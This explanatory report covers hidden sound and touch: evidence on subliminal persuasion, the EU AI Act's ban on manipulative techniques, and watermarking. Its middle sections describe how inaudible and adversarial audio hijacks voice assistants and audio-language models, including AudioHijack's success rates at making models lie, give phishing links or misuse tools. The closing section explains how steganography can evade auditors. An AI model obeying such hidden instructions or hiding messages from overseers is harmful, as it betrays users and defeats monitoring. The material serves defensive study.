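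Williams and Bargh reported in 2008 that people who had held a warm pack were more likely to choose a reward for a friend over one for themselves. Lynott, Corker and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 861 people and found no such effect. AromaGen and the heated ear-worn devices show that machines can deliver smell and warmth, but there is no good evidence that either would reliably steer a decision.

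### Self-help tapes and advertising

A subliminal stimulus is one that people can't consciously perceive because it is too brief, too faint or masked. The idea became famous in 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing messages during films had raised a cinema's sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola. He later admitted he had too little data to support the claim.

Companies then sold audio versions. A National Academies Press chapter describes a tape on which listeners consciously heard only ocean sounds. According to the tape's brochure, it also contained dozens of statements such as "I am a secure person", each repeated hundreds of times in an hour.

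In 1988 Philip Merikle examined subliminal tapes from four companies and found no sign of speech in the recorded signal. Listeners also could not distinguish the tapes from placebo versions, even when they had to choose one or the other. He concluded that the tapes contained no hidden messages that could conceivably affect behaviour.

*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (Greenwald, Spangenberg and colleagues, 1991) tested whether such tapes worked. The researchers recruited more than 200 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem and gave them commercial tapes to use daily for about a month. They swapped the labels on half the tapes, so some people who thought they were improving their memory were playing a self-esteem tape. Neither the participants nor the people running the sessions knew which tapes were mislabeled.

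This design separates the effect of the recording from the effect of believing in it. If the hidden messages worked, memory should have improved most among people with a memory tape, whatever its label. It did not, and the self-esteem tapes had no specific effect either. Memory and self-esteem scores rose somewhat in all groups, possibly because of practice on the tests or a general placebo effect. Yet more than a third of participants believed they had improved in the way advertised on the label.

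Self-reports are therefore a poor way to test hidden audio. People who suspect their smart speaker is influencing them may report effects that don't exist, just as satisfied customers of the tapes did. The experiment was too small to rule out a very weak effect, and it tested only the products on sale at the time.

Research on advertising leads to a similar conclusion. Charles Trappey's 1996 meta-analysis of 23 studies found a correlation of about 0.06 between subliminal advertising and people's choices. For two otherwise equally popular products, that corresponds to roughly 53% of people choosing the promoted product with the hidden message and 47% without it. A new experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Trappey considered the effect negligible. If it were real, it might still matter to a company with millions of customers,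 but small studies and selective publication could also have produced a correlation this weak.

### Brief effects that do survive testing

*Myth*, a teaching guide from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the claim that subliminal messages can change behaviour as a myth. That is reasonable for the commercial claims, but it doesn't mean the brain ignores everything people fail to notice.

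The clearest evidence comes from priming, in which one stimulus changes how people respond to the next. In *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996) hid a word behind visual patterns, then asked people to classify a second, visible word by its meaning. The hidden word influenced their answers only if the second word followed within about a tenth of a second. An effect that short would end long before someone finished listening to a list of products.

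Priming can also occur with sound. In *Subliminal Speech Priming* (2005), Kouider and Dupoux hid spoken words among speech-like noises. People could not identify the hidden words, but they recognised a word faster when the same word had just been hidden in the noise. Hidden words related only in meaning had little effect. This is good evidence that people can process speech they don't notice, but it doesn't show that hidden words can change decisions such as what to buy.

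Other experiments did change people's choices, under favourable conditions. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary's Fantasies*, repeatedly flashed the name of an iced tea too briefly for people to notice and then offered them a drink. The hidden name made people more likely to choose the iced tea, but only if they were thirsty. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, people's existing drinking habits limited the effect. In both studies, people chose soon after the flashes, and the message encouraged something they already had a reason to do.

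Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 133 studies that presented words incidentally and then measured behaviour. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation. In many of the studies participants could see the words, so the figure doesn't apply only to hidden stimuli. It may also be too high, since several well-known priming results have failed to replicate in larger studies. The evidence as a whole makes small, short-lived effects plausible and lasting changes of mind unlikely.

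### What the EU law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative AI practices. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, divides the ban into four conditions, and the ban applies only if a system meets all of them.

First, the ban applies only if somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. It covers both the company that provides a system and the organisation that deploys it. The ban would not cover an ordinary recording with faint words in it, because a recording isn't an AI system.

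Second, the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. No person needs to have intended this, so a chatbot that learned to manipulate people during training can meet the condition. Incidental manipulation doesn't meet it if the provider took suitable precautions against harm.

The third condition is material distortion of behaviour. The technique must have the objective or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A minor influence is not enough. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, a standard borrowed from consumer law, but they can consider the effect on a particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised.

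*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) criticised the draft Act's focus on behaviour and proposed covering preferences too, because a system could change what people want now and affect their actions much later. The final text kept the word "behaviour". The European Commission counts effects on opinions and beliefs when it assesses whether someone's decision-making was impaired, but a decision still has to follow. The shifts in opinion that Frantzi and colleagues measured after spoken conversations with GPT-4o would probably not meet this condition by themselves.

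Fourth, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can affect someone other than the person manipulated. Whether it is significant depends on how severe, widespread and lasting it is, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant. Harm can also build up over time, but Krook (2025) doubts in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the ban will prevent harm from months of seemingly insignificant conversations with a chatbot.

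The ban also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as effectively a fifth condition, and describes the overall threshold as high and partly subjective. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

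### How the guidelines treat sound and touch

The European Commission's *Recital 29* page, which gives the official explanation accompanying the ban, lists audio, image and video stimuli that people can't perceive. The list doesn't include touch, but it begins with "such as", so it isn't exhaustive. The page also says virtual reality could make manipulation easier, because it gives a system more control over what people perceive.

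In its guidelines, the European Commission explicitly adds touch. Its examples of subliminal techniques include:

- sounds or spoken messages played at low volume or masked by other sounds;
- subtle physical sensations that people perceive unconsciously and that can affect their emotions or behaviour;
- sounds too quiet for the human ear to perceive under normal conditions;
- directing attention towards one thing so that people don't notice another.

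These are examples of techniques, which are lawful unless the other conditions are also met. The examples aren't evidence that the techniques work. The third is especially doubtful, because a sound that the ear doesn't register has no obvious way to influence anyone. The Commission requires a subliminal technique to be capable of influencing behaviour, so such a sound may not qualify.

Misdirection, the last example, is much more plausible. People clearly felt the vibrations in Wang and colleagues' maze, so these were not subliminal in the usual sense. But the Commission's list would probably cover a similar cue that kept a shopper from noticing a cheaper option.

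Under the guidelines, the ban can also cover sound that people can hear. One example of purposeful manipulation is background audio that makes users so anxious that they come to serious harm. An example of deception is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam. A companion app that imitates human speech and emotion to make users dependent could also fall under the ban if it leads to significant harm.

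### A narrow or broad meaning of "subliminal"

The Act doesn't define "subliminal", and researchers disagree about how much it should cover. Franklin and colleagues describe two definitions from earlier work. The narrow one requires people to be unaware of the stimulus itself. The broad one requires only that they are likely to be unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works or of its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs.

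An experiment with wine illustrates the difference. North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999) alternated French and German music beside a supermarket wine display for two weeks. Customers bought 40 bottles of French wine and 8 of German when French music played, and 12 of French and 22 of German when German music played. Few who answered a questionnaire thought the music had affected their choice. Customers could hear the music, so it was not subliminal under the narrow definition, but it might be under the broad one.

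Franklin and colleagues prefer the broad definition because people can notice a stimulus, such as the vibration in *Dark Haptics*, without noticing that it is manipulating them. Another, more practical argument for it is that stimuli people don't notice seem to have such weak effects that a ban limited to them might never apply to anything.

The European Commission's wording is close to the broad definition, although most of its examples would fit the narrow one. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, goes further and counts deepfakes, political messages tailored to someone's personality, and networks of automated social media accounts as subliminal techniques. On that reading, "subliminal" covers almost any influence whose workings are hidden.

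There are good reasons for a narrower reading. The Act lists manipulative and deceptive techniques separately, and these categories would add little if "subliminal" already covered most hidden influence. The Commission also says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines. The broad definition would also cover much ordinary advertising, since few people know exactly how an advert affects them. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that effects on values and opinions are a highly subjective criterion that could be difficult to apply.

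The choice of definition may matter less in practice than the debate suggests. An audible technique that isn't subliminal can still be manipulative or deceptive, and authorities must establish distortion and harm whichever label applies. The guidelines don't settle the definition, because they are non-binding and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

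### Enforcement and changes up to December 2026

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but sources give different dates for when authorities could begin to enforce it. The law firm Arthur Cox dates penalties from 2 August 2025, whereas a 2026 review by the European Commission dates the enforcement rules from 2 August 2026. The dates appear to differ because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect in August 2025, while its chapter on how national authorities investigate products and handle complaints took effect in August 2026.

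Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but in March 2026 the official list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action over a prohibited practice, according to an earlier post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series. No case under Article 5(1)(a) appears to have followed by early December 2026.

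Lawmakers extended the list of prohibited practices through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They don't address hidden sounds or vibrations. A Portuguese government summary of the Commission's 2026 review, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, describes work on any further prohibitions as still at an early stage.

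### A faint advertisement on a smart speaker

Suppose an AI assistant plays music on a woman's smart speaker while she decides which coffee to order. Under the music, it repeats a brand name too quietly for her to notice. She orders that brand. In a second version, the assistant belongs to a gambling company and the hidden words encourage her to place a bet.

| Condition | Coffee | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
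| AI system on the market or in use | Yes | Yes |
| Subliminal technique | Yes | Yes |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Probably not | Probably not |
| Likely significant harm | No | Possibly |

For speech masked by other sounds, the ban's requirement of a subliminal technique is easier to establish than its other requirements. The Commission gives such speech as an example, and it counts as subliminal under both the narrow and the broad definition.

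Distortion is much harder to establish. The company may have intended to change her choice, and the ban covers systems with that objective. But the European Commission always requires a plausible causal link between the technique and its effect on behaviour, judged partly by existing scientific knowledge. The research on priming suggests that the hidden name might help her recognise the brand a moment later, but gives little reason to think the name would substantially impair her ability to choose. A regulator would have a stronger case if the company's own trials had found that the hidden words increased orders.

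The coffee version also clearly fails the harm test, because buying a different brand costs her little. Gambling could cause serious financial loss, especially if the company targeted people with an addiction. Even then, the regulator would have to link the loss to the hidden words rather than to the game, the visible adverts or the addiction.

A subliminal technique that works can still fall outside the ban if its purpose is harmless. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include those that use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. An AI version of the 1991 self-help tapes would probably be lawful for the same reason, provided the company didn't deceive people about what the product could do.

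Other laws have lower thresholds. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) notes that the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive already bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications. The ban doesn't require significant harm, but the directive covers only advertising with images, so it would not apply to a speaker that only plays sound. Consumer law could still apply to the coffee advert, because an unfair commercial practice need only be likely to make an average consumer make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Showing this would still require some evidence that the faint words can influence a purchase.

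## Sounds that carry commands to devices without people noticing

A sound that people don't notice can control a device, though it probably does little to change their minds. Researchers have used hidden sounds to make a phone start a video call and to make commercial AI services email private information. These were controlled tests, and the largest recent study sent sound files directly to the models instead of playing them in a room. Defences can stop many of these commands, but attackers can adapt to some defences, and others cause frequent false alarms.

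### How a device can respond to something people miss

Researchers have published three main kinds of inaudible command: ultrasound, altered recordings, and speech buried under other speech.

Ultrasonic commands exploit a flaw in microphones and their amplifiers, which slightly distort the sounds they process. The distortion adds frequencies that weren't in the original sound, and some of these can fall within the hearing range even when the original did not. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed in *DolphinAttack* that the added frequencies can form words, so the device records a spoken command in a room that seems silent.

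Altered recordings exploit the way an audio-language model (a language model that accepts sound as input) interprets sound. The model learns which patterns in a recording go with which answers, but it doesn't process sound as people do, so a change that a listener would take for faint noise or a slight echo can strongly affect its answer. Researchers with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes would push it towards an answer they choose. The changes don't have to sound like speech, even to someone listening for them.

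Buried speech exploits the limits of human attention. At a party, people follow one conversation and miss most of the others, but a model receives the whole recording and may act on a quieter voice in the background. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, Hou, He and colleagues tested five audio-language models against four types of attack, including interfering audio, and found large differences between the models. The safety benchmark VoxSafeBench also includes a task with overlapping speech.

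### From phone assistants to television adverts

Zhang and colleagues tried ultrasonic commands on seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, across 16 kinds of device. They made an iPhone start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and interfered with an Audi's navigation system. Each attack worked on at least one system, but not necessarily on all. Inaudible commands worked from at most about 175 centimetres away, according to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), so an attacker would have needed a sound source close to the device.

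In *CommanderSong* (2018), Xuejing Yuan and colleagues altered songs to contain hidden commands that a speech recognizer picked up. Such results did not carry over easily to products. In *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022), Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella made hidden commands with the best available tools and tested them on an Amazon Echo. Some worked, but too rarely for an attacker to rely on them.

The best-known cases outside the laboratory involved ordinary speech that everyone could hear. In January 2017, a San Diego television station broadcast a story that set off Echo speakers in viewers' homes, and the speakers tried to order dollhouses, according to Digiday. Three months later, Burger King ran a television ad designed to trigger Google devices. In the ad, an employee says, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?", as Kell (2017) reports in *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google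 Devices Without Permission*.

Google soon stopped its speakers from responding to Burger King's advert, although they still answered when a real person asked the question, according to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017). The speakers took their answer from Wikipedia, so the advertiser had no control over what they said. Pranksters had edited the burger's page to list "toenails" and "cyanide", according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*.

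Smart speakers also wake up by accident. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) played television programmes, news and other recordings to 11 speakers from eight manufacturers. They found hundreds of sounds that the speakers wrongly detected as a wake word. These accidents mainly threaten privacy, because once awake, a speaker sends sound from the room to the manufacturer.

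### Hidden instructions for audio-language models

Older voice assistants could carry out only a fixed set of commands. Some audio-language models can now search the web, download files and send email, so a hidden instruction can do more damage.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called AudioHijack on 13 openly available models. It assumes that the attacker can alter a recording but can't see or change what the user asks about it. For example, a user might ask an assistant to transcribe a meeting without knowing that one of the speakers had tampered with the audio.

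AudioHijack succeeded in 79% to 96% of attempts on average, even with user requests that the researchers had not used when preparing the sounds. They then tried it on three commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral:

| What the attack made the service do | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say it could not hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
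| Refuse the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Give a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool, such as web search | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The results were weakest for Voxtral Small because the researchers had prepared the sounds on a smaller model from the same family. The method requires access to a model's internal parameters, which companies publish for open models but not for most of their leading ones. Chen and colleagues did not test the attack on ChatGPT or Gemini, so the results don't show whether either is vulnerable.

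The commercial figures also overstate how often a newly made recording would work. For each type of misbehaviour, the researchers used 50 recordings that had already succeeded on their own copy of a model. On their copy of Microsoft's model, tool misuse succeeded about 85% of the time. If 58% of those successes carried over to the commercial service, then

0.85 × 0.58 ≈ 0.49,

so about half of all new recordings would work on both. That is still a serious weakness in a service that can send email.

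It is less certain that people would fail to notice. Chen and colleagues did not test the recordings on human listeners. They judged the disguise by using numerical measures to compare each altered recording with a version of the original that already had an echo added. Someone who knew the original might therefore notice the echo, though probably without suspecting an attack.

The researchers sent all the recordings as files, so the tests involved no loudspeaker, background noise or distance for the sound to travel. They leave tests on real phones and smart speakers to future work. In *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, Christian suggests that a video playing in the background could hijack a smart speaker. AudioHijack may be able to do that, but the experiments don't show it.

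Chen and colleagues told Microsoft and Mistral about the problem. According to Christian, Microsoft replied that the researchers had tested the model directly, whereas developers normally build it into applications and can add further protection. This is a fair point about the test, but developers may not add that protection. Mistral did not respond to *IEEE Spectrum*'s request for comment.

There is some evidence that altered sound can still affect a model after travelling through the air. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, played a disguised sound through a laptop, recorded it on a phone and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio, an open model. The model produced the words the researchers had chosen in all ten runs. The researchers don't report the distance between the laptop and the phone, and they counted a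 run as a success when the model wrote the words, not when a device carried out a command.

*Sirens' Whisper*, by Ling, Hu and colleagues, reports that sounds listeners could not tell from ordinary background audio made both commercial and open models comply with requests they should refuse. The way a request is spoken can also change how often a model gives unsafe answers. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) found that Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 4 of 95 requests spoken in a neutral voice and to 38 of the same 95 spoken in a panicked voice.

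None of these studies documents a criminal using hidden sound against real users. Doug Szajda, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond, says attempts to trick commercial voice systems are still mainly demonstrations. Some attacks could go unreported, because a victim of a hidden command might never learn what caused the damage. The public record can also make attacks seem more common than they are. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* classifies AudioHijack as an AI incident, although the entry describes a research demonstration and identifies no victim. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation.

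### Filtering and detection

Phones already filter out ultrasound, but only after the microphone has picked it up. By then, the distortion has created a copy of the command within the hearing range, and the filter lets that copy through. Manufacturers would have to change the microphone itself or look for traces of the distortion in the recording. Zhang and colleagues proposed defences of both types.

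Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels, and a detector called EarArray uses this difference to identify inaudible commands. It did so with 99% accuracy, according to the survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023). EarArray would not help against altered recordings or buried speech, because both use sound within the hearing range.

Simple processing can stop an altered recording from working, because the changes have to be precise. When Sadasivan and colleagues compressed their re-recorded sound before giving it to the model, the attack never worked. Slightly changing the sampling rate also stopped it. Noise reduction stopped it only at full strength, and telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference. The researchers warn that an attacker who knew about the processing could prepare a sound that still works after it.

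Chen and colleagues tested whether similar processing could reveal an attack. They distorted each recording and checked whether the model's response changed more for altered recordings than for ordinary ones. This detected attacks little better than guessing. They suspect that the distortions failed to remove the attack's alterations. If so, processing that stops one attack may not stop another.

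Two other defences relied on the model itself. Warning it about hidden instructions, with examples, reduced the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points for most types of misbehaviour. Asking it to check its own answer against the user's request caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless answers, or about one false alarm a day for someone who makes 25 requests daily. The model was especially poor at detecting attacks that had made it refuse a request, probably because it also refuses some requests in normal use.

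Hidden instructions shift the model's attention toward the recording and away from the user's request, and the researchers' best detector looks for that shift inside the model. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers changed the attack to make the shift smaller, the detector caught only 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. A developer could still use such a detector as one layer of protection, but would need access to the model's internals.

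Stronger defences can also make an assistant less useful. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared two defences on ten open models. They studied jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get an unsafe answer, but the trade-off is likely to be similar for hidden commands:

| Defence | Average success of attacks | Harmless requests refused |
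|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 17.1% |
| Separate filter on the audio | 16.5% | 30.7% |
| Cautious instructions to the model | 6.4% | 46.1% |

A low attack rate is not enough to show that a defence is practical. Few people would keep an assistant that refused nearly half of their harmless requests. The refusal rate would probably be lower in everyday use, because the harmless requests in this benchmark cover the same topics as its harmful ones.

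### Checking the speaker or the action

An assistant could obey only its owner's voice, but smart speakers generally don't work this way because manufacturers want guests to be able to use them. Schönherr and colleagues explain that voice profiles on these speakers personalise the answers but don't control who can wake the device. A similar voice or a recording can also fool these profiles. In 2017, Siri required the owner's voice for its wake phrase, and Zhang and colleagues still activated it.

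Recognising the speaker would not help much against AudioHijack, because the user really does make the request and the hidden instruction is in a recording she chose to share. Her assistant would correctly recognise her voice and still follow the attacker's instruction.

Asking for confirmation is more promising because it doesn't depend on detecting the sound. One test by Chen and colleagues provides some accidental evidence for this. They tried to make Voxtral Mini read the user's calendar and email the entries to a stranger. The model often asked for permission before sending the email, and the attack succeeded only 59% of the time, compared with at least 89% for single-step tasks. The same two-step attack succeeded 95% and 83% of the time on the two other models tested.

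A success rate of 59% is still far too high. The model itself decided whether to ask, so a hidden instruction could sometimes lead it to skip the question. A separate program that blocks every outgoing email until the user approves it would be more reliable. But it could be annoying, and people who have to approve every small action may start saying yes without listening.

Confirmation also protects people only if they know what they are approving. In a now-patched flaw reported by SafeBreach, Gemini did not read link text aloud, so a user could say yes to what sounded like an ordinary question and unknowingly authorise something else, according to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* (2026). A safer confirmation would state the full action, such as "Send your calendar to this address?", and read out the address.

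### When another AI system is the source

These are all attacks on a device's input. An AI system's output becomes relevant when its sound reaches another device's microphone, as when a second smart speaker picks up the answer about the woman's tablets.

In the closest test of this, Esposito and colleagues found that an Amazon Echo would obey commands in audio it was playing itself. Under the best conditions it carried out 99% of them correctly, and the commands could control lights and door locks or buy things on Amazon. The researchers also tried the attack in three volunteers' homes, where it mostly worked without anyone noticing. Amazon rated the weaknesses they reported as medium severity.

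Most of these commands were ordinary synthetic speech, which anyone nearby could have heard. An audible command can still go unnoticed if the room is empty or the people in it aren't listening. A safety test that covers only hidden sounds would miss such commands.

The University of Texas at San Antonio describes an attack called NUIT, in which the microphone of a device playing a video picks up a signal in the video's sound. A laptop, a car's audio system or a smart-home speaker can also transmit the signal to a different device.

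An assistant could also set off another one by accident. Schönherr and colleagues' results suggest that some ordinary answers will contain a phrase that a nearby speaker wrongly detects as its wake word. To prevent television from doing this, Amazon's speakers compare sounds with stored fingerprints of known adverts, and its servers check whether many devices are waking to the same sound at once. Neither method is likely to recognise an answer that an assistant has just composed for one household. The major manufacturers also check the wake word a second time on their servers, which should help more because it doesn't require the sound to be familiar.

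The sampling rate of a system's audio output limits which commands it could contain. Gemini Live's 24 kHz rate is too low for ultrasonic commands, but it doesn't rule out commands at frequencies people can hear.

In the experiments by Zhang, Esposito, Sadasivan, Chen and their colleagues, people designed the sounds and chose the commands. The results show that devices can carry out commands in sounds their owners don't notice. None of the experiments tested whether an AI system would produce such a sound unprompted.

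## Data hidden in sound: watermarks, steganography and device-to-device signals

Besides commands that devices act on, sound can carry hidden data that has no effect until software reads it. Many companies now openly add such data to AI speech and music as watermarks, and EU law requires them to mark AI-generated audio. There is no published evidence of an AI system hiding messages in sound unprompted. Language models can pass traits to each other through training data that looks meaningless, but nobody appears to have tested this with sound.

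### Watermarking and steganography

Steganography means hiding a message inside content that looks or sounds ordinary. Like watermarking, it works in sound because software can measure small changes that listeners miss.

A watermark shows where a recording came from, so it needs to survive editing, but the company using it can announce that it exists. A steganographic message fails as soon as somebody suspects it is there, even if they can't read it. If a smart speaker's answer about two tablets contained a watermark, anyone with the right detector could learn that an AI system had produced the speech. Only the intended recipient would know to look for a steganographic message in the same answer.

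### Audio watermarks in use

AudioSeal, an openly available watermark from Meta, uses two neural networks trained together. One adds a faint signal to finished speech and the other detects it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes how the training accounted for masking to keep the signal hard to hear. The detector scores every moment of a recording separately, according to *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), so it can locate a short synthetic passage in a longer one.

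The simplest watermark conveys only whether it is present or absent. AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, which has 65,536 possible values, enough to identify the model or version that made a clip. WavMark, another method, fits 32 bits into each second of sound. That is close to the 39 bits a second that Coupé and colleagues estimated for the words in speech, but a watermark normally repeats one short message instead of carrying new information each second.

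To watermark audio, Google's SynthID converts it into a spectrogram, a picture of how its frequencies change over time. It adds the watermark to that picture and converts the result back into sound, as Google DeepMind explains. Google published a detailed paper on the image version, *SynthID-Image* (2025), but doesn't appear to have published how many bits the audio watermark carries.

*Dream machine* (2026) reports that OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Kakao have adopted Google's SynthID, which had marked more than 100 billion items, including images and video, by May 2026. The music service Suno is also adding audio watermarks, as Tate (2026) reports in *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable*. Anyone can upload a clip to Google's Gemini app and ask whether it contains a SynthID watermark. In October 2026 Google also launched a separate website for checking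 content from its own tools and those of its partners, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

Finding a watermark is much more informative than not finding one. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, began using SynthID in June 2026, initially for speech made by free users and some paid features. None of its older audio carries the mark, according to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* A SynthID check would therefore miss a voice cloned with ElevenLabs in May 2026, as well as one from a company that uses no watermark or a different one.

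### Compression, editing and re-recording

Fletcher of ElevenLabs claims that the company's SynthID marks survive when people trim a clip, speed it up or convert it to another file type. Researchers have tested openly available watermarks more thoroughly. *SoK* (2025) surveyed 22 audio watermarks and reproduced nine of them. None withstood all the tests, which included ordinary signal processing, physical distortion and processing by AI models.

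Tests from 2026 suggest that audio watermarks are particularly vulnerable to neural codecs. These compression programs rebuild a recording from a short series of codes and may discard the fine detail that contains the watermark. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) notes that speech generators use these codecs too, so a recording may pass through one even if nobody is trying to remove the watermark.

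*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) measured the damage by passing marked audio through the neural codec EnCodec four times. The AudioSeal detector then found only 11.2% of its marks, and the WavMark detector found none. The paper's own watermark, DeltaMark, did much better, but its message was often damaged even when the mark was still detectable:

| Treatment with EnCodec | DeltaMark detected | Whole message recovered |
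|---|---|---|
| Four passes at 24 kilobits per second | 89.3% | 24.6% |
| Compression to 6 kilobits per second | 92.5% | 37.0% |
| Compression to 3 kilobits per second | 54.6% | 4.1% |

An investigator could learn that a voice message was synthetic without being able to tell which model made it. Training against EnCodec doesn't fully explain DeltaMark's advantage, because a version without that training still had a detection rate of 87.0% after four passes. DeltaMark probably does better because it puts its signal in a compressed representation of the sound, where it is less exposed to this kind of processing than in the waveform.

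*NeuMark* (2026) found the same weakness in older watermarks, though AudioSeal remained highly competitive under ordinary signal processing. Speed changes were difficult for every method it compared, because they shift the timing that a detector relies on. These results don't contradict ElevenLabs' claim about SynthID, a different watermark, but they are a good reason to test that claim independently. Both papers introduce new watermarks, and researchers usually choose comparisons in which their own method does well.

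Re-recording matters most for a smart speaker. If the woman's brother records the answer on his phone and sends it to a friend, the sound passes through a loudspeaker, the room, a microphone and probably a messaging app's compression. A watermark that survives each step separately may not survive all of them together. ElevenLabs doesn't include re-recording in its list of changes that SynthID survives.

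### The EU's marking requirement

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Providers that break it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

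The Act doesn't specify which technique to use. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a recognised way to comply. It generally calls for both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique is currently good enough, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the sound. A loudspeaker doesn't play it, so only the watermark could reach the brother's phone.

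According to the law firm Freshfields, the code accepts a single layer for an AI system inside a closed, technically controlled physical product. That might cover a talking toy that generates speech offline. An earlier draft required audio watermarks that the public could read, but the final code softened that requirement. Someone with a suspicious clip may therefore have to try several companies' detectors.

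A listener learns nothing from a machine-readable mark unless they check for it. The Act separately requires organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose this to people. Article 50(2) doesn't mention vibration, so AI-generated haptic output appears to need no mark.

### How well a message can be hidden

An auditor looking for a steganographic message has a harder task than someone checking for a known watermark, because the auditor doesn't know what the signal looks like. Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defines how well a message is hidden by comparing the probabilities of ordinary and message-carrying content. Let P(x) be the probability of a particular recording x when there is no message, and Q(x) its probability when there is one. The relative entropy between the two is

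D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) ÷ Q(x)).

The sum covers every possible recording. If each recording is as likely with a message as without one, D is zero and no test of the recording can do better than guessing. Cachin calls a method ε-secure if D is at most ε bits.

This sets a limit on any detector. A detector sorts recordings into two groups, "alarm" and "no alarm", and sorting can't create a difference that wasn't already there. The relative entropy between the sorted results is therefore also at most ε. If the detector never raises a false alarm, it puts all ordinary recordings in the "no alarm" group. Call the share of message-carrying recordings that end up there β. Then

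log₂(1 ÷ β) ≤ ε, so β ≥ 2^(−ε).

When ε is 0.1 bit, β is at least 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93, so the detector misses at least 93% of the hidden messages, however much computing power it has. By the same reasoning, even if it is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary recordings, it still misses at least about 83% of the messages.

Collecting more recordings can help a great deal. If 100 independent recordings each contribute 0.1 bit, the relative entropy for the whole set is 10 bits. The minimum miss rate for an auditor deciding whether the set contains messages then falls to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. The actual miss rate may be higher, because the formula gives only a lower limit. Still, auditors should keep long runs of audio from the same system instead of testing a few short clips.

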